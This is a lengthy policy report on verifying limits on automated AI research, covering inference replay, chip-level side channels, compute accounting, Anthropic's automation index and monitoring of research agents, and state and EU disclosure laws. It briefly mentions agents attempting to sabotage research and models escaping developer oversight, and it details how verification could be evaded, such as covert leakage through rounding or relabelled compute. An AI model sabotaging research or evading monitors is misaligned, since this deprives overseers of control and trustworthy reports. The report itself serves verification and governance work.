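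If the checks succeed, the verifier knows that the sampled traffic came from the declared computations, but not whether the rules allowed them, which Cankaya and colleagues treat as a separate problem. It also does not know what else the chips did, unless a compute account shows that the declared work took up all their time.

This gap matters for automated research because the results can be tiny. The largest remaining leak comes from the model's answers. Small rounding differences between chips leave some doubt about which word the model should have chosen, and a prover could use that freedom to encode a message. A cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take two milliseconds. Faking hardware failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day,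 which would still get the description out in 80 days. The description may not need to leave if the developer trains its next model in the same building.

Network taps inside the cluster would help with this. Baker and colleagues describe taps on the links between chips and their memory, or between servers, where they would be easier to install but reveal less. A tap that could also send data might fill most of the cluster's memory with random numbers and then request them back. If the cluster returned them all, little memory would have been free for a hidden model at that moment.

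### Replaying inference exactly

The secure facility needs a reliable way to tell an honest record from a false one, but a model can give slightly different results for the same prompt. Chips round after each addition, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and software. Earlier methods such as *DiFR* (2025) tolerate small differences, so a dishonest prover can still hide some things.

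In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that standard inference software rounds the same way every time under the same conditions. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. To reproduce the rounding, the verifier must know the chip model, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the number of requests normally changes during use, and recording it takes one number per step.

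The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it matched the real chips' intermediate results exactly, including all 71 million values compared in one type of layer.

A verifier can check a small random sample of the records, much as inspectors in Shavit's scheme check a sample of chips. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. For typical requests to a large model, the arithmetic for those checks would keep about three server processors busy for a day, or perhaps 30 with the extra computation needed to imitate the chips.

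A match proves that the declared model and software produced the recorded output from the recorded input. Replay can also reveal secret requests added to the same batch, because a change in batch size often changes the rounding. *BlockLock* (2026) instead makes the output identical whatever else is in the batch, at least when the model always picks the most likely next token. This would simplify replay, but Cankaya points out that such software also removes the evidence of batch size from the output.

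The method covers only inference. Training software often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so anyone replaying a training run still has to accept approximate matches, although developers can choose versions that add in a predictable order. Inference may also be less repeatable in practice than Cankaya's tests suggest. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs on the same chip gave different text.

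Replay detects false records of what the chips computed, but it cannot show whether the work was allowed. An accurate record of forbidden research would therefore pass.

### Same computation, different purpose

A bank's coding agent repairing a payment system and an AI developer's agent rewriting a training program could both run the same model on the same type of chip, read files, write code and run tests. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates training from everything else, so even a perfect version would put both agents in the same category. Their data did not include a server handling many users at once or a comparison of agents doing different jobs.

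Network records might show that one request came from the bank and the other from the developer's staff. This narrows the search, but a developer's staff also use agents for billing software and legal documents. A verifier could look for agents that start training jobs, since those jobs would show up on other chips, but customers' agents may start training jobs too.

An experiment is just as hard to tell from permitted fine-tuning. The bank might adapt a model using 50,000 of its letters to customers. A researcher might run the same program on the same letters to find out whether a new way of ordering the data helps a model learn. The chips would draw the same power, and an exact replay would give the same weights. The difference is that the researcher will compare the result with another run and use what they learn in a later model.

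Whether a job counts as research therefore depends on other jobs and on what people do with the results. An ordinary service can even become an experiment afterwards, if the developer's engineers notice that the bank's model learned unusually quickly and work out why. A verifier could look for groups of runs that differ in only one setting, but customers also run these when tuning a model. Later changes to the developer's training code would be stronger evidence, but the chips' signals don't show them.

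A rule could avoid the question of purpose by limiting something the verifier can measure, such as all training by the developer's own staff, but it would also restrict staff who train spam filters.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning makes even the simpler distinction between training and inference less useful. The model's attempts at tasks are inference, and the weight updates that follow are training. The developer can run the two on different chips and send the new weights to the inference chips after each update.

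A single job might use 900 chips to generate attempts and 100 to update the weights. A perfect classifier would label 900 chips as inference and 100 as training. A verifier that counted only the training chips would miss nine-tenths of the compute. If it counted all 1,000, it would need a reason not to do the same for a company that was serving customers on 900 chips and fine-tuning an unrelated model on the other 100.

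Taps inside the cluster might show that the two groups are connected by detecting the regular delivery of new weights to the 900 chips. Companies also send new weights to the servers that handle customer requests whenever they update a product, so the verifier would have to judge by how often the weights were sent. A developer that improves its public model every few minutes from users' feedback would be training the model and serving customers at the same time.

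If the same chips do both the generating and the training, their sensor readings mix the two. Rahman and Tajdari do not list any reinforcement learning among their workloads. The closest workloads are a model that learns while it serves requests and training diluted with 2 to 20 times as much inference. Before the classifier was trained on any disguises, it labelled 52 to 60 percent of these correctly. After training on other disguises, it caught all of the first kind and 87 percent of the second. Reinforcement learning might be harder to detect from the building's power meter, because Kimpson and colleagues tested only runs in which all the chips work in step, and the generating and training chips need not do so.

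*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules as models gain more from extra computation during use and from light fine-tuning. For automated research, this has largely happened already, because the agents that plan and write the experiments run on inference.

### A hundred false alarms a day

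Even a very good classifier for forbidden research would raise mostly false alarms, because violations are rare. If a data centre runs 10,000 workloads a day, of which 10 are forbidden, a classifier that catches 95 percent of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will raise 9.5 real alarms (0.95 × 10) and 99.9 false ones (0.01 × 9,990), or about 109 in all. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for the easier task of detecting training, it would raise about 316 alarms, of which 3 percent would be real.

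If an inspector needed half a day for each of the 109 alarms, the data centre would need about 55 inspectors, and 50 of them would be investigating innocent work. A second automatic test with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave about nine real alarms and one false one. But a second power sensor wouldn't make independent mistakes, since a permitted fine-tuning job that resembles training in one sensor's readings will resemble it in the other's. The second test has to use another kind of evidence, such as the job's declared purpose, a replay of its records or its code.

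Watching for longer also reduces false alarms. A detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate in every five-minute window would raise about three false alarms a day at a compliant data centre. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from many windows and had only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. This works because a frontier training run lasts for weeks. A ten-minute experiment fills only two windows, which leaves little evidence to combine.

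A verifier can find a research programme without investigating every alarm. If the 10 illicit jobs recur daily and inspectors choose 20 of the 109 alarms at random, they have about an 85 percent chance of picking at least one real case on any given day, and about 98 percent over two days. Ten inspectors could check 20 alarms a day. The calculation assumes that an inspector who opens an illicit job will recognise it. This raises the problem of purpose again, because the inspector would have to see what is in the job to judge it.

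### What closer access would expose

The table shows how the transparency-security tradeoff applies to each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What the verifier could learn | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Building power meter | Whether a large, synchronised job is running | Timing of the developer's big runs |
| Chip sensors | Which chips are training | How heavily the developer uses each chip |
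| Fast current probe | The same, without trusting the operator's software | Possibly the model's design and weights, and users' text |
| Hashes and replay | Whether the records are true | Weights and stored data, to whoever runs the replay facility |
| Code, job records and experiment logs | What changed from one run to the next | Unpublished methods and research plans |
| Agents' instructions and reports | What the agents were asked to do and what they found | Research strategy and, if customers' agents are included, customers' data |

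Even signals with no readable content can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover models' designs and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. Limiting the probe's speed might reduce this risk with little loss of accuracy. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept one reading in 256, their accuracy fell only from about 97 to 95 percent. They did not test how much less a spy could learn at the lower speed.

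Hashes can also leak information. Nobody can recover the text from its hash directly, but a verifier could hash millions of likely phrases and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess up to about seven likely tokens this way in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each hashed message.

Replay needs the exact weights, which are among the most valuable things a rival could take from the developer. A mathematical proof could avoid handing them over. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* lets a verifier check a 70-billion-parameter model's output in 46 seconds by testing random parts of the computation, without seeing the weights. But producing each proof took about 13.9 hours, so one machine would need about five years to prove 3,200 outputs. For now, a verifier would need to run the replay in a guarded facility that both sides accept.

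Even if inspectors opened code and logs only for flagged jobs, in the example they would open those of about 100 innocent jobs a day, or more than 36,000 a year. Inspectors from a rival state would soon have a good picture of the whole laboratory. This is the best argument for AI inspectors that report one bit. It is also an argument for accepting a less sensitive classifier, because each false alarm reduces the prover's secrecy and takes up the verifier's time.

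### How ready the tools are

None of the three teams tested its system in a working frontier data centre. Rahman and Tajdari used real chips, but never more than eight at a time, while a frontier run uses thousands. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat their work with a real group of chips and an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads so that others can try to fool their classifier.

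The gateway device is still a design, though its parts exist. Stock exchanges already use similar network taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. The device would still rely on someone searching the building for hidden transmitters, a problem they leave to others.

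Exact replay is closest to practical use, since it works with unmodified inference software and needs little extra record-keeping. Cankaya repeated inference for several large models on rented chips, but the program that imitates the chips covers only Nvidia hardware and has been checked only on the small Qwen model. Most frontier models use a more complicated design, and Cankaya expects the method to work on them but has not tried it.

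A laboratory could test the sensor classifier on its own cluster now, because the chips already produce the readings and the laboratory has no reason to falsify them in its own test. It also knows which of its jobs are experiments, which are customers' fine-tuning and which are reinforcement learning. The test would measure how often the classifier flags ordinary work. Until that rate is known, estimates of how many inspectors are needed are of little use.

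## Accounting for a developer's compute and measuring research automation

A verifier who cannot tell what each job is for can still ask the developer for totals. A compute account states how a developer used all its chip-hours, divided into categories such as pre-training, experiments and serving customers. If the categories add up to everything the chips could have done, the developer cannot have run a large undeclared programme on those chips. A rule could then limit one category without limiting the others.

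### Moving chips away from risky research

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a pacing rule that would require an account of a developer's compute. Once a developer crossed a threshold, the government would offer it incentives to move chips and staff from risky research to permitted uses, including new applications, defences against misuse, customer service and safety research. AI progress under the rule might still be much faster than it is today, and IFP does not argue that present conditions justify a slowdown.

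IFP suggests some illustrative thresholds. One is the rate at which successive models improve on tests they have not yet saturated. Others are events, such as an AI system finding an efficient attack on a widely used encryption method, or a series of incidents with misaligned models that together cause more than a set amount of harm. An attack on encryption would be easier to recognise than a change of pace, but the developer might be the only one who knows about it. A rate is harder to establish, even from inside the developer, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed.

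Once a developer had crossed the threshold, the verifier would need to know how many chips did each kind of work before the rule took effect and how many do so now. It would also have to judge whether the work that the developer calls safety research really is safety research. A busy data centre would be suspicious under a full pause but normal under this rule, because most of the work is allowed to continue in the same buildings.

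IFP wants companies to publish much of the necessary information, including how they divide compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other later training, research outside training, and commercial inference. It also asks how much compute they spend on experiments designed by AI systems compared with those designed by people. But IFP recommends against requiring these disclosures by law, and would reserve legal mandates for information about how companies manage risks. Voluntary figures may be enough to inform policy, but a company facing a limit would have a reason to stop publishing them.

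### Building the verification tools

IFP thinks a government could already enforce limits on companies in its own country by threatening legal action. Agreements between states are harder to enforce, and today they would probably require large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. Without better tools, IFP warns, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing it". By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification.

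Its main remedy is an AI Verification Consortium that would bring together industry, philanthropy and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium would decide which facts about AI workloads it needs to verify and by when, then pay teams to build the tools. It would also arrange shared test hardware, since one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

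Prizes would go to teams that solve well-defined problems, such as classifying workloads from sensor readings that an operator has tried to disguise, or speeding up mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given output. In earlier contests on such proofs, organisers paid out more than $4 million, and average speed-ups ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold. One recent method takes 13.9 hours per proof. An 11-fold speed-up would cut that to about 75 minutes, which is still too slow for routine use.

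A more ambitious contest would give each team a small cluster and have the teams make mock agreements about how to use the clusters. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. Most published tests are run by the people who designed the method, so an independent opponent would be an improvement. IFP concedes that no contest would match what a state's intelligence service could do.

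The programme would end with a pilot data centre that combines all these parts. IFP also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build prototypes, as it once did for detecting Soviet nuclear tests. It wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres abroad. Foreign governments may trust tools less if the United States helped build them, but IFP considers speed more important for now.

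These tools would not fully meet the needs of IFP's own rule. The proposed prize for workload classification would reward identifying broad types such as pre-training, inference and reinforcement learning, but safety research and research on new capabilities use all three.

### Measuring how far research is automated

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much AI systems contribute to AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. Some require experiments, such as comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others rely on surveys or on tracking activity inside a company, including the number of researchers, the actions agents may take without approval, and incidents in which agents tried to sabotage research. Companies already keep staff records, but only some have begun to build the systems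 needed to detect sabotage.

The measure of research automation closest to a compute account is how a developer divides its compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference includes the coding and research agents the developer runs for itself. If it grows faster than inference for customers, the developer is probably automating more of its research. If both double, the company may simply have grown.

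Chan and colleagues expect this measure to be fairly easy to collect because companies already track compute to control costs and plan large runs. Assigning each use to a category is harder. One program could label the jobs that staff submit to a cluster, and another could label the logs of agents' work. But companies organise research differently, so the same label could cover different things at two laboratories.

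Internal inference can also change for reasons other than the amount of automation. If engineers make a model run on a third of the compute, internal inference will shrink even though the same agents are doing the same work. Internal inference may be a small share of compute in any case. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, predicts that a leading company will spend only 5 to 10 percent of its compute on running automated researchers, compared with 35 percent on their experiments and 20 percent on generating training data. This prediction suggests that a verifier should not wait for agents to take up most of the chips.

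Another measure is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research and development / total research and development costs × 100

A developer's capital share is the portion of its total research spending, including labour, compute and other costs, that goes to capital such as compute. The share should rise if AI systems replace people, but it also rises when a company buys a larger training run, so on its own it is a poor test of research automation. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, and a projection for 2025 put it at about $9 billion. If its research staff had cost $1 billion in both years and it had no other costs, its capital share would have risen from 83 to 90 percent, whether or not agents had taken over any research.

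All such measures could also miss the most important step in automation. AI systems might do nearly every task while one human task, such as choosing the research direction, still limits overall progress. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures. Chan and colleagues add that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened.

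They rate data on compute use as highly sensitive because it shows competitors how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. They suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which might combine it into industry-wide totals. Those totals would help a government follow the trend but could not show whether any one company had kept to a limit.

### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

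Epoch AI has published the most detailed public estimate of a frontier developer's compute. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so its payments to cloud companies covered nearly all its compute. News reports based on documents for investors put those payments at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so research compute would have cost $2 billion in 2024. Because nobody outside OpenAI knew how it separated training from research, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

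Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the following year. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures multiply to about $130 million and the high ones to about $1.2 billion, although the three are unlikely all to be at the same extreme. Epoch AI puts all the final runs together at about $500 million, which gives the following account:

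| Use of compute | Estimated cost in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The middle row covers trials at increasing scale, synthetic data, basic research and anything else that came before a released model. A verifier who checked only the final runs would have seen about a fourteenth of the spending. The estimate does not separate people's experiments from inference by research agents. Such inference was probably a minor use of compute in 2024, but a rule on automated research would target it.

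The evidence is also indirect, and the figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections because the investor documents date from that September. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and reports of large losses, and found it plausible. The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. A government negotiating a limit could not rely on figures this uncertain, but financial records can still provide a check on a developer's account.

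Newer figures show how fast the totals have grown but not how companies divide them. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical price in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, $50 billion would pay for about 2.9 million H100s running all year.

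### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

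By August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Because so much work was just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement in the model could have moved much of it over that line. The increase therefore does not mean that AI systems became 26 times as useful in six months.

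IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 headings, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels.

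Using two instances of Claude does not make the ratings independent, since both may share the same blind spots. If Claude tends to overlook a short human correction that saved a project, it may do so both when investigating and when rating. Changing the rating model could also move the index without any change in the research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of an industry-standard method.

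The score depends as much on the list of tasks as on the ratings. A list based on July's records leaves out any kind of work that appeared later. If each task counted equally, splitting one AI-led task into two would raise the score. Anthropic hopes other developers will publish comparable figures, but the figures would be comparable only if the developers agreed on the list and on how much each task counts.

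Even a perfect score would measure who does the work, not how fast the models improve or how many chips the agents use. A rule that capped the AL4 share would also be easy to meet on paper, because a person could move a task from AL4 to AL3 by instructing the agent more often, even though the agent might still do nearly all the work.

Anthropic's other figures are closer to an account of its compute. At any moment in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. If each agent produces 50 tokens a second and each H100 produces 100 to 1,000, those agents would occupy 1,500 to 15,000 H100s. Anthropic also reported that in the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute for the part of that research driven by AI.

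### Ten thousand unexplained chips

To check an account, a verifier compares what the chips could have done with what the developer says they did:

unaccounted compute = available chip-hours − explained chip-hours

Explained chip-hours include time when chips were idle or under repair. Suppose a developer has 500,000 H100-equivalents, which can supply 12 million chip-hours a day, and the verifier can explain 98 percent of those hours. A 2 percent error is good by most accounting standards, but here it amounts to 240,000 unexplained chip-hours a day, equivalent to 10,000 H100s running constantly.

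Ten thousand chips running at full speed, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, perform 10¹⁹ FLOP a second in total. They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which California's law applies, in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Real workloads run well below full speed, but small experiments need so little compute that the slower speed hardly matters.

| Work | Compute | Time at full speed | Time at 30% of full speed |
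|---|---|---|---|
| An experiment the size of GPT-2's training | 10²¹ FLOP | 100 seconds | 6 minutes |
| A trial at 1% of a 10²⁶ run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 days | 4 days |
| All the experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 days | 6 days |
| A run at California's threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 116 days | 386 days |

The gap is ten times the size of the hypothetical hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. At the same token rates, a developer that used half of it for agents could run between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. All of Anthropic's agents on its main platform might use no more compute than a 2 percent error in accounting for the compute of a developer this size.

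A verifier can narrow the gap by observing for longer, provided the errors are random. If the account were off by about 2 percent each day, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the average over 100 days would be off by about 0.2 percent, or 1,000 chips. A steady diversion of 10,000 chips would then be obvious. But many errors repeat every day, such as an agreed allowance for broken chips that is too generous or an inventory that omits a building. Averaging cannot remove such errors, so the verifier has to find their causes.

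Better accounting would not reveal a single small experiment. On chips running at 30 percent of full speed, an experiment using 10²¹ FLOP takes about 930 chip-hours, or one part in 13,000 of what the developer's half a million chips supply in a day. No one is likely to track chip use that closely, so accounting can at best put an upper limit on the size of a hidden programme.

The choice of unit also affects the error. Chip-hours measure how long a job occupied chips, while a FLOP count also depends on how hard the chips worked. If the verifier thinks a job ran at 30 percent of full speed when it ran at 33 percent, its estimate of the FLOP count is off by about a tenth, far more than the gap in the example. Chip-hours would be easier to check, and the verifier could use power readings to confirm that chips listed as idle were idle.

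### An account that balances can still mislead

Unaccounted compute falls to zero when the developer assigns every chip-hour to a category, even if the categories are wrong. Suppose the same developer uses 250,000 chips for automated research, and a pacing rule requires it to cut this to 150,000. It reports that it has moved 100,000 chips to safety research and customer service, and the totals match exactly. The verifier still has to find out whether those chips are doing different work or the developer has only relabeled it.

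The developer need not be lying. Training an agent by reinforcement learning to follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. A trial of a new model on customers' requests is both a service and an experiment. Staff who lose chips for one project will look for a permitted category in which to continue it, as people do with other budgets. OpenAI's researchers openly did something similar in August with the chips freed from Astra.

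One of IFP's mock agreements would allow reinforcement learning only if it aimed to improve a model's alignment, with a trusted AI auditor approving each case. IFP says such a rule "may be impossible to verify in principle". IFP's main proposal depends on much the same distinction between safety and capability work whenever a developer moves chips from capability research to safety research.

Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety would give companies an incentive to meet the target without doing more safety research. Anthropic notes that some safety research needs expert time more than chips, so the 6 percent it reported may understate its effort. A company could meet a higher target by giving its safety researchers chips they had little use for, while the people it needed stayed on other projects. It could also meet the target only in the weeks when someone was measuring, since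 data from a single week in July is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

Random checks of individual jobs would make false labels riskier. IFP compares this with a tax audit, where the possibility of being checked deters cheating even if nobody examines every receipt. If 2 percent of the chip-hours labelled as safety research were mislabelled, an auditor who drew 150 jobs at random, in proportion to their chip-hours, would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false label. To recognise it as false, the auditor would also have to read the code and ask the staff what the job was for.

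Simpler categories would leave the verifier less to judge. A rule could cap all the compute that a developer does not use to serve outside customers, whatever its purpose. The verifier could then concentrate on whether the outside customers were genuine. This would limit automated research more strongly but would also restrict safety research, the opposite of what IFP wants.

### What an outsider could audit

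Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Today a company may gain from reporting high figures because investors and recruits like rapid progress, but under a pacing rule it could lose chips by reporting the same figures. Candid voluntary reports in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how candidly companies would report once a limit applied.

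Some parts of an account would be much easier to check than others.

| Reported figure | Evidence from outside the developer | What would still be hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours | Chip sales, cloud bills and power use | Chips rented through another company |
| Customer service | Payments and network traffic | Research carried out by customers or for partners |
| Large training runs | Saved copies of weights and replay | Earlier experiments that shaped the run |
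| Experiments and research agents | Sampled jobs and agents' logs | The purpose of each job |
| Automation index | A second rating of the same tasks | Whether the records and list of tasks are complete |

Rented chips help an auditor because their owner keeps its own records and has no obvious reason to hide a customer's use. But renting also makes compute harder to count, because the auditor would have to combine several suppliers' records without counting a chip twice or omitting one that each company assumed the other had reported. SpaceX, for instance, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

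The automation index would be fairly easy to check. If an auditor re-rated about 800 of Anthropic's 15,000 tasks, chosen at random, the result should be within three percentage points of that of a full re-rating. People or another company's model could do the rating, which would test for biases that Claude's two instances share. But the auditor would need to read internal records, and Anthropic would have to show that it had not left any out before the auditor drew the sample.

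A verifier could estimate how much research agents did from the records used to monitor them for dangerous behaviour. On Anthropic's main platform, a monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, and a second system reviews the actions afterwards. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Agents on other platforms would need separate checks.

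Outsiders learn much less from a published summary. In its May review, METR criticised the wording and coarse questions of Anthropic's staff survey. It also objected that Anthropic had summarised important evidence, and that its argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

METR's later access to Anthropic is probably the closest an outsider has come to auditing a frontier developer's account. A German version of the resulting report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says that METR saw data on training compute in each area, figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for future models. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledged that the public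 had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Anthropic plans to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting access to its staff and systems. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that they will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of employees. They could compare job records with suppliers' bills throughout the year and question staff when a category suddenly grew. If they work under METR's terms, however, Anthropic will be able to redact any non-public information from what they publish. A rival laboratory would then have to rely on the evaluators' word when deciding whether to keep its own chips idle.

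## Laws that require reports on internal use

Anthropic chose to give METR access and could redact what METR published. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union are making some disclosure mandatory by requiring developers to report on models they use internally, which is where automated research takes place. These laws require developers to look for severe risks and tell officials what they find, but they don't limit AI research or its speed.

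### Transparency and verification

Transparency means that a developer gives others information about what it is doing. Verification also requires evidence that would look different if the information were false. Suppose a developer reports that people reviewed 80 percent of the changes its AI agents made to its training code last quarter. The report is transparent, but officials who receive only the figure have to take it on trust. An auditor with access to the change records could draw 100 at random. If the true share were 60 percent, the auditor would expect to find about 60 reviewed changes and almost never 80. The test would depend on the developer having recorded every change.

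Most of the laws are meant to increase transparency. California's legislators wrote that they intended "to create more transparency", and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same phrase. According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Illinois went further by adding independent verification.

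### What each law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid the law by splitting a run into weekly updates.

The duties on internal use apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The framework must cover risks from internal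 use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight.

The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it chooses "another reasonable schedule". The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model it keeps internal does not need one.

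New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York adds a register of large developers and an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law.

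Illinois's governor signed the state's version on July 6, 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported that it was the first American law to require annual outside audits of AI developers, and that lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how companies that sign it can meet them. For models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the code requires a detailed Model Report that describes how the developer has used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Of all these rules, this one comes closest to directly requiring developers to report on automated research.

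| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and a large developer, for models at least partly developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | General-purpose models on the market, with extra duties from 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments, which outside auditors check | Safety framework, and a Model Report once the model is on the market |
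| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | European AI Office |
| Frequency | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Every three months | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | When the model's abilities change materially |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
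| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil action by the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025 |

The state laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the start date of California's law. Only the attorney general can sue under New York's law, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

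### How internal models escape the rules

Before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined the California, New York and EU rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and found that all of them could miss models that a company does not release.

California and New York require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear when the requirement applies. The word might refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. A research team could use a model for months and still call that use an experiment.

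The EU text is harder to interpret. It covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but it mentions models only when a developer places them on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, partly addresses this by counting a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal research agents, since a developer has to connect an agent to tools and servers before it can do much. They doubt that the Act's exemption for systems built only for scientific research extends to developing commercial models.

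No court has tested this reading, and its consequences are unclear. Kwon and Casper also write that regulators would mainly receive a high-level framework for internal models, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. But if building a model into an internal tool puts it on the market, the Model Report should be due too.

Internal models also change between reports. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it and connect it to new tools every day in February. Both American laws let the developer decide which changes are large enough to disclose. If 13 weekly updates each made a model 2 percent more efficient, it would be 29 percent more efficient by the next quarterly summary, even though the developer could reasonably have called every update minor. The EU code has a similar weakness, because the provider judges whether a change has undermined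 its earlier case for safety.

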